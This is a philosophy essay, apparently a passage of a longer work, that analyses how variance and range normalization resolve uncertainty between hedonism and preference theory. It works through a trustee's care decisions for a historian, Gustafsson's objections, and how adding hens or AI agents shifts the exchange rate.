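The fact that a theory with very high stakes would otherwise dominate her decisions doesn't justify equal spread either. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad if Teller was right.

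**Preventing domination.** Someone who rescales theories deliberately can accept all of this. She is worried about views like the near-absolutism that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe, on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose she has a credence of 0.0001% in this view and otherwise believes in utilitarianism. If the two views agree about the value of a life, a lie is as bad in expectation as the loss of 10⁹⁴ lives, so she may not lie even to save everyone on Earth. She can resist this without appealing to fairness towards utilitarianism, because she is almost certain the other view is false and doesn't want it to determine everything she does.

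The objection about stakes still counts against her, though, even without an appeal to fairness. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a theory with more to gain or lose should weigh more, because that is the purpose of considering stakes as well as probabilities. They also observe that tiny probabilities of enormous value cause trouble in ordinary decisions under uncertainty, as when a person has some small credence that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers. They expect the best solution there to be the best one for uncertainty between theories too.

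If they are right, rescaling moral theories addresses one half of a general problem with a method that can't be used on the other half. It also fits badly with their argument about Sophie, who can't tell whether her doubt about chickens is factual or moral. Deliberate rescaling would make this difference matter, because she would count the stakes in full if she was unsure what chickens experience, but would have to shrink them if she was unsure what makes something a person.

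The objection that equal spread understates the stakes on hedonism is weakest when hedonism and preference theory can't be compared at all. The objection is true only if hedonism has higher stakes than preference theory, and it can't have higher stakes if there is no fact about how their stakes compare. MacAskill and colleagues defend equal say only for theories that can't be compared.

Nobody can be unfair to a theory, so the reason for equal influence has to come from the agent's own position. Her credences are her only information about how much weight each theory deserves. An exchange rate that gives hedonism more influence has the same effect as extra credence in hedonism, which she has no grounds for. This seems a sound argument for some kind of equality, but it doesn't tell her how to measure influence, and the answer still depends on which options she counts.

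It also doesn't apply to the many people who have at least a vague opinion about the rate. A trustee who believed that pleasure and satisfied preferences would be incomparable even if both mattered could reasonably treat the two theories as incomparable too. For people with vague opinions, MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing credence between versions of a theory that rank everything alike but differ in how much is at stake, and then maximizing expected choiceworthiness as usual. A trustee who finds a rate of 1 more plausible than a rate of 1,000 could begin to do this without normalization, although her answer would still depend on which theory's unit she held fixed when she took the average.

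## Which options are counted, and with what weight

The trustee calculated her rate of 2 from the four plans in front of her, but she could have used the options in every decision she might face as a trustee. Following Amartya Sen, philosophers call these two approaches narrow and broad. Narrow normalization gives theories equal spread over the options in the present decision, so each decision gets its own rate. Broad normalization gives them equal spread over the options in all the decisions the agent might face, so the same rate applies to every decision.

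Suppose half of the trustee's decisions are like the choice between plans A to D, and half are about the typesetting of the historian's book. The historian has strong views about typesetting, but it brings her very little pleasure or irritation. The four possible designs have the same P values as plans A to D, in order, and H values a thousandth as large. As before, the narrow rate is 2 for the care plans and 0.002 for the designs, and the top two options tie in both decisions.

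To get a broad rate, the trustee averages the variances of the two decisions. The average is 10 for H and 5 for P, so r = √10/√5 = 1.41. She should now choose plan A, which is best on hedonism, and the second design, which is best on preference theory. This division seems sensible, since on hedonism the care plans matter far more than the designs, while on preference theory they matter equally.

Broad normalization has two versions. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the spread within each set of options and average it over the sets the agent might face, which is the method used in this example. Sepielli had suggested pooling all conceivable options and measuring the spread of the whole pool. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors object that on many moral views the value of an option depends on what else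 is available, so it has no single value to put into the pool. The two versions can give very different rates. When half of the trustee's decisions were about a herd of cattle, pooling gave a rate of 4.9 and averaging gave 2.

### Reasons for broad and reasons for narrow

MacAskill and Ord have defended both approaches. Their paper with Cotton-Barratt favours broad normalization, and their book with Bykvist tentatively favours narrow.

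The paper's main objection to narrow normalization is that some decisions have higher stakes on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on a Kantian view, but narrow normalization gives the decision the same importance on both. Sepielli had already made this objection to Lockhart's principle, and added that the principle compares the same two options differently in different decisions.

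MacAskill and colleagues reply that both complaints depend on there being a fact about how the theories compare. They use normalization only for theories that can't be compared, so there is no such fact that could make a narrow rate wrong.

This answers the charge of misreporting comparisons between theories. But hedonism by itself implies that a difference between two care plans matters a thousand times as much as the corresponding difference between two designs, and narrow normalization discards that comparison. This is awkward for a book that advocates using all the information that theories provide when making decisions under moral uncertainty.

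They themselves prefer narrow normalization for other reasons. It helps with what they call infectious incomparability, the threat that a slight credence in a theory with incomparable options will make most of an agent's options incomparable. It is also easier to apply, because the trustee can estimate H and P for four plans, but to use a broad rate she would have to know roughly where each plan falls among all the options she might ever face.

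Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede the practical point, but say they are seeking a criterion of what is correct under moral uncertainty, which is separate from the rules people should try to follow. This distinction is fair, though of little help to a trustee who has to act. Still, ease of calculation is an advantage only if the resulting rate helps settle the decision, and a narrow rate doesn't do so in the simplest decisions.

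### Two options at a time

Suppose the trustee has only two options. One is better by h units on hedonism, and the other is better by d units on preference theory. With two options, all the statistics compared so far are proportional to the gap between them, so every narrow method gives r = h/d. If her credence in hedonism is p, the lead of the option that hedonism favours is

ph − (1 − p) × (h/d) × d = (2p − 1)h.

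This is positive whenever p is above one half, no matter how small h is or how large d is. A trustee who was 51% confident in hedonism would have to spare the historian a moment's discomfort even if the historian lost her life's work as a result, and a trustee who was 49% confident would have to let the historian suffer agony for a slightly better typeface.

In these cases, the formula always sets r to the value that makes the stakes cancel, so narrow normalization is the same as acting on the likelier theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject that rule partly because it ignores stakes. They could reply that comparing stakes is meaningless when the theories themselves can't be compared. If so, the formula gives the trustee a way to choose without an exchange rate between pleasure and satisfied preferences, even though it produces a value for r.

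With three theories, the same feature makes an agent's choices cyclic. In the example in the appendix to the Journal of Philosophy paper, an agent has a credence of 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each of S and T. The theories assign these values to three options.

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If she can choose only between X and Y, the better option on each theory gets 1 and the worse gets 0. Y is better on R and T, which have a combined credence of 0.7, so she should choose Y. Between Y and Z, Z is better on R and S, whose combined credence is also 0.7, so she should choose Z. Between Z and X, X is better on S and T, whose combined credence is 0.6, so she should choose X. Every narrow method gives these three verdicts, because the scores it assigns to two options depend only on which is better on each theory.

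A fixed scale would change only the verdict on Z and X. Theory R puts Z ahead of X by 2, while S and T each put X ahead by only 1. If the agent keeps the values in the table, Z leads X by 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2. The three options then score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the ranking is no longer circular.

A trustee with only two theories can't be led in such a circle, because her rule ranks each pair of options as the more probable theory does, unless that theory ranks them equally. If her credences are equal, she faces a milder version of the problem. For example, a plan A⁻ might be slightly worse than A on both theories, worth 5 on hedonism and 0.5 on preference theory. A and B tie when they are the only options, and so do B and A⁻. She could therefore exchange A for B and then B for A⁻ without taking an option that her rule ranks lower, and end up with a plan that is worse on both theories.

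### Options that nobody would choose

A diner who prefers fish to chicken shouldn't switch to chicken on hearing that the beef is unavailable. Contraction consistency is the general principle that if some options become unavailable but all the best ones remain, the same options should still be the best.

Narrow normalization violates it. In the trustee's original choice, plans C and D are worse than A and B on both theories, so she would never choose C or D. The table shows what happens when C, D or both are unavailable.

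| Available plans | r by range | r by variance | Verdict at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | A and B tie |
| A, B, C | 1.33 | 1.31 | A |
| A, B, D | 3 | 3.06 | B |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | A and B tie |

Without D, the H values are less spread out, so each hedonic unit counts for more and A wins. Without C, the same happens to the P values and B wins. Someone who wanted the trustee to choose B could therefore withdraw C, without changing anything about A or B.

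MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case using a related method for theories that only rank options. A manager, Jason, must choose between three applicants. He has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. On each view, the method gives each applicant a score equal to the number of applicants ranked below them minus the number ranked above. Weighting these scores by Jason's credences gives C 0.2, A 0 and B −0.2, so C comes first. If A withdraws, B comes first instead, because Jason has 60% credence in views that rank B above C.

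They are unsure how serious this is, and say it would be reasonable to adopt a broad account because of it. On balance they accept the violation, because they think the usual reasons for contraction consistency are weak here. One reason is that an agent who violates it might be open to a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together leave her with something strictly worse than she started with. They cite Arif Ahmed's argument that agents with cyclic preferences can avoid money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, responds that a very modest use of backward induction, reasoning back from the agent's last choice to her first, is enough to rebut Ahmed's defence.

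The other reason comes from elections, where voting rules that violate contraction consistency tend to reward voters who misreport their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories can't misreport anything, and that an agent who pretended that hedonism ranked her options differently would deceive only herself. But the trustee still has no more reason than the diner to change her mind because an option she had already rejected is gone.

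*Intertheoretic utility comparison* states, without proof, that no other statistic would avoid this. A method for combining theories satisfies the Pareto condition if it never ranks one option below another that is worse on every theory. It is independent of irrelevant alternatives if its ranking of two options doesn't depend on any others. According to the post, the only normalizations that meet both conditions are dictatorial, meaning that one theory determines the ranking whatever the others imply.

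The example of R, S and T suggests why. If the verdict on X and Y may depend only on their values, and the zero and unit of each theory are arbitrary, then the agent can learn from each theory's two values only which option is better on that theory. The agent can do little except compare credences, which led to the circle.

The trustee can avoid this problem by fixing a rate before she looks at her options, because the rate supplies information that the options lack. At r = 1.41, she chooses A from any of the sets in the last table. Broad normalization can supply such a rate, but that rate depends on the options she might face in other decisions, so dropping some of those or giving them less weight would still change it.

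### Splitting an option in two

The variance also depends on how finely an agent divides her options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options and two theories, U and V.

| Option | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 22 |

The values on each theory have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so they can be added without rescaling. Suppose the agent notices that there are two ways of carrying out option 4, with no morally relevant difference between them. If she counts these as separate options, she has five values on each theory. On U, the mean falls to 8 and the variance rises to 59.2. On V, the mean rises to 12.4 and the variance to 66.2. To make the variances equal again, she has to shrink the values on V by about 5% relative to those on U.

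That is enough to change some choices. If the agent has a credence of 0.39 in U, option 4 scores 13.42 before the split and option 1 scores 13.12. After option 4 is split into two versions, each version scores 12.69 and option 1 scores 12.79, so option 4 loses its lead.

The book's solution, which its authors credit to Cotton-Barratt, is to use a measure, which gives each option a weight so that all the weights sum to one. If option 4 has a weight of ¼, the weights of its two versions must sum to ¼. Each value then counts toward the mean and the variance in proportion to its weight, so both variances stay at 54. It doesn't matter how the ¼ is divided, because the two versions have the same values.

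A measure keeps the result from changing when an option is redescribed, but not when one is added. Suppose a fifth option really becomes available, with the same values as option 4 on both theories. Gustafsson observes that the agent's measure gives the original and its duplicate more weight together than the original had alone. If she normalizes narrowly and all five options have the same weight, the variances are again 59.2 and 66.2. He thinks duplicates shouldn't affect what a conscientious person does. A broad rate avoids the problem, since it doesn't change when a new option is added to a particular decision.

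Range normalization needs no measure for either purpose. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five methods (range, variance, mean absolute difference, max-mean and mean-min) and finds that only the range is unaffected by duplicates, because a second copy of the best or worst option leaves the maximum and minimum unchanged. The range is also unaffected by irrelevant details such as the colour of ink. The post calls it the dumbest of the five, but these two properties give it the best formal record.

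### Where the weights come from

The measure answers the objection about splitting whatever the weights are, but the rate depends on what they are. Suppose the trustee uses only her four original plans. She divides a total weight of w equally between A and D, which differ mainly in how much pain they involve, and the remaining 1 − w equally between B and C, which differ mainly in what happens to the book. Both means are still zero, and

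r² = (36w + 4(1 − w)) / (w + 9(1 − w)) = (4 + 32w) / (9 − 8w).

With equal weights, w is ½ and r is 2. If w is 0.2, r is 1.19 and she should choose A. If w is 0.8, r is 3.37 and she should choose B. Her opinions about pleasure, preferences and the plans are the same in each case. As w goes from 0 to 1, r rises from ⅔ to 6, and no other weighting of the four plans can take it outside those limits. Range normalization gives a rate of 2 as long as every plan has some weight.

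Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject the natural proposal that the trustee weight options by how likely she currently thinks she is to face them. As she learns more and makes further decisions, some options become more likely and others drop out, so the rate would change. She could then know that, if she chose the option she ought to choose, she would wish she had chosen another, only because her choice had changed the rate.

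They propose instead using her fundamental prior, which is her credence before she takes account of any evidence. Since no evidence can change it, the rate stays the same throughout her life. They take no position on what determines the fundamental prior. Subjective Bayesians think people may start with any coherent credences, so on their view it is just a psychological fact about the trustee. Objective Bayesians think rationality limits which starting credences are permissible, perhaps to only one set.

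On the subjective view, two trustees with the same evidence and the same credences in hedonism and preference theory could get different rates because they started with different expectations about which decisions they might face. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors accept that the correct normalization can differ from person to person. On the objective view, the rate might be the same for everyone, but finding it requires specifying the correct prior over decisions, including how much probability it gives to decisions about animals and AI agents. Neither Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors nor MacAskill and colleagues specify this prior.

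Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a person should conscientiously do now depends on priors she had in the past. This objection has less force on the objective view, where the prior is a standard for evaluating beliefs and not a record of what someone once thought. Gustafsson also endorses a complaint by Marcus Pivato, who reviewed the book, that its authors add the measure ad hoc because their method fails without it. This complaint is harder to answer, because the examples of splitting show that variance normalization needs some measure but give no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

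A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests a less arbitrary measure, which picks a theory at random and gives weight only to the policy that is best on that theory. For the trustee, this puts all the weight on A and B. The rate is then the gap between A and B on hedonism divided by the gap on preference theory, or 4/2 = 2, and the two policies tie. With two theories, this measure gives the same result as counting only two options, at least in the choice between each theory's favourite.

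### A plan that is worse on both theories

Gustafsson's main objection concerns choices made in sequence. In his central case, an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon favour one of them, but does not know which one. Suppose the theories are hedonism and preference theory, and the trustee expects her credence in the favoured one to rise to 0.6. The decision she then faces also depends on which theory the argument favours.

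| News favours | Option | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Risky treatment | 5 | 1 |
| Hedonism | Safe treatment | 4 | 4 |
| Preference theory | Risky treatment | 1 | 5 |
| Preference theory | Safe treatment | 4 | 4 |

Each decision has two options, so under narrow normalization she should act on the likelier theory, and she takes the risky treatment either way. She can calculate the expected value of this policy on each theory in advance. If hedonism is true, the news has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the expected value on hedonism is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on preference theory. Taking the safe treatment either way is worth 4 on both. Her rule therefore commits her to a plan she knows is worse whichever theory is true. The argument doesn't rely on comparing hedonic units with preference units, so those who deny that such comparisons are possible can't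 dismiss it on that ground.

It may seem contrived for a philosophical argument to determine which treatments are available, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a chance event independent of the news determines their availability. The risky option is now worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. An agent who follows the more likely theory takes the risky option only when it is better on that theory. With the same shift in credence, her expected value is 5.3 on each theory, but she could have had 6 by always taking the safe option.

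One reply is resolute choice, where the trustee makes a plan before the news arrives and keeps to it even if it no longer looks best. Gustafsson objects that the trustee would be ignoring moral evidence, which a conscientious person wouldn't do, and that the moment of planning has no more authority than later ones.

Another reply is to normalize over complete plans instead of the treatments available at each point. Of the four plans, playing safe throughout is worth 4 on each theory, and taking every risk is worth 3.4 on each. Taking the risk only if the news favours hedonism is worth 4.6 on hedonism and 2.8 on preference theory, and taking it only if the news favours preference theory is worth 2.8 on hedonism and 4.6 on preference theory. The two theories have the same spread, so r = 1, and the totals are 8 for playing safe, 7.4 for each mixed plan and 6.8 for taking every risk. She plays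 safe, as she should. But what she ought to do after the news depends on the treatments she would have had if the news had been different. Gustafsson thinks options that are no longer possible shouldn't matter to a choice.

He also considers normalizing over all possible options, but objects that the range or variance may then be infinite or undefined, as under total utilitarianism. He adds that using a measure to avoid this leads back to the question of where the weights come from.

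A constant exchange rate avoids the difficulty, even if it is arbitrary. If the news favours hedonism, the trustee takes the risky treatment only if 0.6 × 1 exceeds 0.4 × 3r, so r must be below ½. If the news favours preference theory, she takes it only if 0.6r exceeds 0.4 × 3, so r must be above 2. No single rate meets both conditions. Gustafsson accepts this and suggests that maximizing expected value with an arbitrary but constant rate may be the best available approach.

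His argument therefore counts heavily against narrow normalization but hardly at all against a broad rate based on a fixed prior. The broad rate's weakness is that nobody has said what the prior is. Its defender also has to accept that the rate depends partly on options the trustee can no longer reach. But the rate was fixed before the sequence began, and changing the treatments in one branch would not alter her choice in the other.

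### Variance voting in a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman faced the question of which options to count when they tried to program the method in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained small neural networks to act on a mixture of utilitarianism and deontology, a family of theories that judge acts by rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a series of situations, called states, and learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the reward with the choiceworthiness of each action under each theory. Their program moved around a grid in versions of the trolley problem, where it could let a runaway trolley hit between one and ten people or divert the trolley towards one person.

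The philosophical papers hadn't said what to take the variance of when an agent makes many small choices in a row. Ecoffet and Lehman used the long-run value of each action according to each theory, assuming that the program continued with its current policy, the compromise it had reached between the theories. In each state they took the variance of these values over all the available actions, weighted equally, and then averaged the variances over the states that the program encountered under that policy. Each theory thus had one scale for all states, as in broad normalization, but the weights on the states came from the program's behaviour rather than from a fundamental prior.

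The scale stayed the same while the number of people at risk varied between trials, so the program diverted the trolley at a lower credence in utilitarianism when more people were on the track. A narrow method would have followed whichever theory had the higher credence.

When all actions were counted equally, adding an option that the program never took could change which of the others it chose. In one version of the trolley problem, the added option was to trigger a "doomsday" worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Both theories ranked this last, but adding it made the program stop diverting the trolley in many cases.

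When the program makes a single choice with five people on the track, diverting the trolley is better by 4 on utilitarianism and worse by 1 on deontology. With only the options of diverting or not, the program should divert if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday as a third option makes the standard deviations 140 on utilitarianism and 4.5 on deontology, which raises the threshold to about 89%. Ecoffet and Lehman considered deleting options that are worse on every theory, but they noted that doomsday would have to be counted again if a third theory rated it as good, however low the credence in that theory.

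If the weights are taken from the program's behaviour, training may never settle. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which this happens. The program has equal credence in two theories and first chooses between two branches, each better by 100 on a different theory. Each branch then leads to a further choice with more at stake on the theory that favours that branch. If the program takes the branch that is better on the second theory, the average variance is 1,252 on the first theory and 1,300 on the second. Equalizing the variances gives the first theory slightly more influence, so the program switches to the other branch. The variances are then reversed, and it switches back.

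Ecoffet and Lehman found that the variances settled in their experiments, although in one version of the trolley problem the program's choices kept oscillating around an equilibrium. They suggested that a program that chose at random between the two branches would be stable in the constructed example, but they didn't test this. In that example, the program calculates its exchange rate from the decisions it meets, so it can change the rate by making choices that affect which decisions it meets. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors used a fundamental prior to avoid this kind of instability.

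## How the rate moves when animals and AI agents are added

Suppose the trustee's fund can now pay to run an AI agent and to treat a flock of hens, as well as for the historian's care. The agent has spent months cataloguing an archive. Assume for now that it feels nothing and that its goal of finishing the catalogue amounts to a strong preference. The hens have a painful foot disease and want little except for the pain to end. As with the historian, the numbers are invented.

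| Option | H | P |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes the catalogue | 0 | 10 |
| The agent loses all its work | 0 | −10 |
| A vet cures the hens | 20 | 1 |
| The disease gets worse | −20 | −1 |

The trustee wants one rate for all her decisions, and the simplest way to get it is to pool the options and weight them equally. Narrow normalization would keep r at 2 for a choice among plans A to D, but the rate would change in any decision that included options for the agent or the hens.

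### From four options to eight

First she adds only the two options for the agent. The squares of the six H values are 36, 4, 4, 36, 0 and 0, which sum to 80. The squares of the P values are 1, 9, 9, 1, 100 and 100, which sum to 220. All the means are still zero, so

r = √(80/6) / √(220/6) = 3.65/6.06 = 0.60.

The H values still run from −6 to 6, but the P values now run from −10 to 10, so range normalization gives 12/20, which is also 0.60.

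If she adds the hens instead of the agent, the squares sum to 880 for H and 22 for P. Variance normalization gives r = √(880/22) = 6.3, and range normalization gives 40/6 = 6.7. If she adds both, the sums are 880 and 222, so the rate is √(880/222) = 1.99 by variance and 40/20 = 2 by range.

The next table shows what happens to the choice between plans A and B. Plan A is worth 6 on hedonism and 1 on preference theory, and plan B is worth 2 on hedonism and 3 on preference theory. As before, A scores 6 + r and B scores 2 + 3r. In this table, r is the variance rate.

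| Options counted | r by variance | r by range | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans A to D | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| With the agent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.60 | 3.81 | A |
| With the hens | 6.3 | 6.7 | 12.32 | 20.97 | B |
| With both | 1.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 7.97 | A, by a hair (a tie by range) |

The historian is the same in every row. Her painkillers work equally well, and she wants to finish her book just as much. But the trustee should give her the strong painkillers if the fund also supports the agent, and the lighter dose if it also treats the hens.

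The rate returns to about 2 in the last row only because of the particular numbers used. If the agent's success and failure were worth 5 and −5 instead of 10 and −10, the rate with both additions would be 3.5 by variance and 4 by range.

### Why human preferences lose weight

Adding an agent with strong preferences makes preferences matter less for the historian's plans, because each theory has a fixed total spread and the agent's options take up most of preference theory's. These options increase the standard deviation of P, which shrinks the normalized values of the historian's plans along with the agent's. The table gives the disagreement about A and B in standard deviations.

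| Options counted | sd of H | sd of P | A's lead on hedonism | B's lead on preference theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans A to D | 4.47 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| With the agent | 3.65 | 6.06 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| With the hens | 12.11 | 1.91 | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| With both | 10.49 | 5.27 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

When the agent joins the pool, B's lead falls from 0.89 to 0.33. A's lead rises from 0.89 to 1.10 because two options with an H of zero reduce the standard deviation of H. The agent's preferences therefore make the historian's preferences count for less against her pleasure. Adding the hens has the reverse effect, since their pain makes her pain count for less against her preferences.

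In the last row the two leads are equal again, but each is less than half its original size. The smaller size makes no difference while the trustee has credence in only two theories. If she also had some credence in an objective list theory on which neither the hens nor the agent mattered, that theory's leads among plans A to D would grow by 41%, because half the options in the pool would be worth zero on it. The objective list theory would then have far more influence on the historian's care than before.

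The closest published case is MacAskill and colleagues' objection to structural accounts, in which a utilitarian starts to count animals. With equal ranges, the value of 100 humans falls from 100 to 20. With equal variances, it falls to about 22 if the three worlds have the same weight. This differs from the trustee's case in that the theory changes rather than the options. In both cases, the arithmetic makes large stakes in one place shrink a theory's stakes everywhere else.

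### An average of separate rates

Each kind of being has a rate of its own, the one the trustee would get from the options for that kind alone. For the historian it is 2. For the agent it is 0/10 = 0, and for the hens it is 20/1 = 20. The law of total variance shows how these combine. It says that the variance of a pool is the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the group means. If w is the weight of a group, V its variance, m its mean and M the mean of the whole pool, then

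total variance = Σ wV + Σ w(m − M)².

In the example every group has a mean of zero on both theories, so the second sum vanishes. The rate is then

r² = Σ wV(H) / Σ wV(P).

This equals the average of the squares of the separate rates, weighted by each kind's share of the total variance of P.

| Kind | Weight | Variance of H | Variance of P | Own rate | Share of the variance of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
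| Human | ½ | 20 | 5 | 2 | 9.0% |
| AI | ¼ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.1% |
| Animal | ¼ | 400 | 1 | 20 | 0.9% |

With all eight options, r² = 0.090 × 4 + 0.901 × 0 + 0.009 × 400 = 3.96, and r is 1.99, as before.

When the means are equal, r therefore lies between the lowest and highest of the separate rates, and adding a new kind always moves r towards that kind's own rate. The size of the new kind's stakes determines how far r moves, and the ratio between its stakes on the two theories determines the direction. Suppose the trustee added two options for a chimpanzee, worth 30 and −30 on both theories. The chimpanzee's hedonic stakes would be five times the historian's, but r would fall from 2 to 1.02 because the chimpanzee's own rate is 1.

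It doesn't take many new options to move the rate a long way. If the options for the agent have a combined weight of w and those for the historian have the rest,

r² = 20(1 − w) / (5(1 − w) + 100w).

A weight of 13% on the agent's options halves the rate from 2 to 1. In a pool of the historian and the hens, a weight of 13.5% on the hens doubles the rate from 2 to 4.

As w approaches one, r approaches the new kind's own rate. The agent's rate is zero, so a trustee whose fund dealt almost entirely with AI agents would choose the historian's care almost entirely by its effect on her pleasure. The more the fund's options affected preferences alone, the less weight her preferences would get. For the hens the limit is 20, and for animals with no preferences r would grow without limit. Ecoffet and Lehman added one millionth to each variance in their program to avoid dividing by zero. If the hens'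 options were worth 20 and −20 on hedonism and zero on preference theory, this would cap r at about 20,000, but the cap is not meaningful because it depends on the arbitrary unit of P.

Their program would also move towards these limits on its own, because it took its weights from the situations it encountered. If more and more of those situations concerned AI agents, its rate would gradually approach the rate for AI agents alone.

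**When the means differ.** The second sum in the law matters if the options for one kind are better on average than those for another. Suppose the trustee recorded the agent's prospects relative to failure rather than to its present state. The agent's two options would be worth 20 and 0, still 20 apart, but their mean would rise from 0 to 10. This would add 22.2 to the variance of P and lower r from 0.60 to 0.48. In the earlier cattle example, a gap between means supplied 100 of the total variance of 120 on hedonism.

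In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid this problem by measuring the spread within each decision and then averaging across decisions. If every decision concerns only one kind of being, their method uses only the first sum. The trustee's rate would then be 0.60 whichever way she recorded the agent's prospects, if decisions about the historian were twice as common as decisions about the agent.

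Range normalization uses only the highest and lowest values of H and P, so the pooled rate is not an average of the separate rates. Among all eight options, the hens' options have the highest and lowest H, and the agent's have the highest and lowest P. The historian's plans therefore have no effect on the rate, and r would still be 2 if their values all halved or doubled. Weights don't matter either, so the agent's options lower the rate to 0.60 even if their combined weight is one in a million.

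Averaging the ranges within decisions restores some of the historian's influence on the rate. If two thirds of the trustee's decisions concern her and one third concern the agent, the average range is 8 on hedonism and 10.67 on preference theory, which gives r = 0.75. Including the agent still lowers the rate, but how much depends on how often the trustee has to make decisions about it.

### Ten copies of each option

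Suppose the trustee lists ten copies of each of the agent's two options, so the pool has 24 members. The squares still sum to 80 for H but now sum to 2,020 for P. If every item on the list has the same weight, variance normalization gives r = √(80/2,020) = 0.20. Pooled range normalization still gives 0.60.

Whether a measure should undo this depends on what the copies are. If the agent can run on any of ten identical servers and the trustee has listed each server separately, there are still only two options that differ in any way that matters. Each copy should then have a tenth of the original's weight, which brings r back to 0.60. But if the fund now supports ten times as many agents and makes a separate decision about each, the extra weight reflects how often the trustee faces these decisions, and the measure should keep it.

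*Intertheoretic utility comparison* counts immunity to copies as an advantage of the range. In this second case, only the pooled version of the range has that immunity. If the trustee instead averages ranges over decisions, r falls from 0.75 to 0.11 as the share of decisions about agents rises from one third to five sixths, which is a steeper drop than under variance.

### Options that affect many beings at once

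So far each option has concerned one kind of being, but many real choices affect several. A rule about electricity prices, for example, could affect both a hospital and thousands of AI agents. Suppose that each of the trustee's options now settles both which of plans A to D the historian gets and what happens to each of N agents. On preference theory, an agent's success is worth 10 and its failure −10, and the trustee adds up the P values of all the beings.

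If she can decide the outcome for each agent separately, she has 4 × 2ᴺ options. Give them all equal weight. The agents' outcomes are then independent across the options, which means that knowing one agent succeeds under a given option doesn't help to predict whether another does. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of P is 5 + 100N, while the variance of H stays at 20. The rate is

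r = √(20 / (5 + 100N)),

which is close to 0.45/√N when N is large.

If instead all the agents have the same goal, they succeed or fail together. Their combined P is 10N or −10N, with a variance of 100N², so

r = √(20 / (5 + 100N²)),

or about 0.45/N. With ranges it makes no difference whether the agents share a goal. The best option is the one where every agent succeeds, and the worst is the one where every agent fails, so

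r = 12 / (6 + 20N),

or about 0.6/N.

| Number of agents | r by variance, separate outcomes | r by variance, same goal | r by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.0045 | 0.0060 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.000045 | 0.000060 |

Even one agent reduces r to 0.44 here, rather than 0.60, because all of the options now affect the agent, instead of only a third.

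The two methods give different results when the agents' outcomes are separate, because successes and failures mostly cancel. With 100 agents, about half succeed in a typical option, and the standard deviation of their combined P is 100. Their combined P ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, although all the agents succeed in fewer than one set of outcomes in 10³⁰. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* uses the same difference in its proof about irrelevant details, where the maximum and minimum combine linearly across independent parts of a policy but the variance does not.

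Few groups of agents are likely to be wholly independent or wholly united. If every pair of agents has a correlation of c between their outcomes, the variance of their combined P is

100N × (1 + (N − 1)c).

The second term is larger than the first once N exceeds about 1/c. If the correlation c between agents' outcomes is 0.01, the rate falls roughly as 1/√N for the first hundred agents and roughly as 1/N after that. With 10,000 agents, the rate is 0.00045, a tenth of what it would be if their outcomes were uncorrelated.

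This correlation depends on how the trustee's options affect the agents, and the agents' goals are only one influence on it. A hundred agents with unrelated tasks will still succeed or fail together if the trustee's only choice is whether to keep the power on. Two agents playing each other at chess, with equally strong preferences for winning, add nothing to the variance or the range if every option makes one or the other win. With ranges equalized, r is as low as 0.6/N only if some option satisfies all the agents and another frustrates them all.

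The trustee's fund helps one historian, but a government's options affect many people. If h people have prospects like the historian's and their outcomes are also independent, the variance of H is 20h and the variance of P is 5h + 100N. Only the ratio of agents to people then matters, so a thousand people and a thousand independent agents give a rate of 0.44, the same as one person and one agent. But if the thousand agents share a goal and the people don't, the rate is 0.014. The agents' shared goal reduces the weight of human preferences by a further factor of about thirty, even though the number of agents and how much each one wants to succeed stay the same.

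Adding animals raises the rate r, but never above the animals' own rate, which is 20 for the hens. If each option settles the outcomes of M flocks like the hens, each independent of the others, variance normalization gives a rate of 8.4 for one flock, 16.4 for ten and 19.5 for a hundred. Adding AI agents without feelings lowers the rate, which keeps falling toward zero as their number grows.

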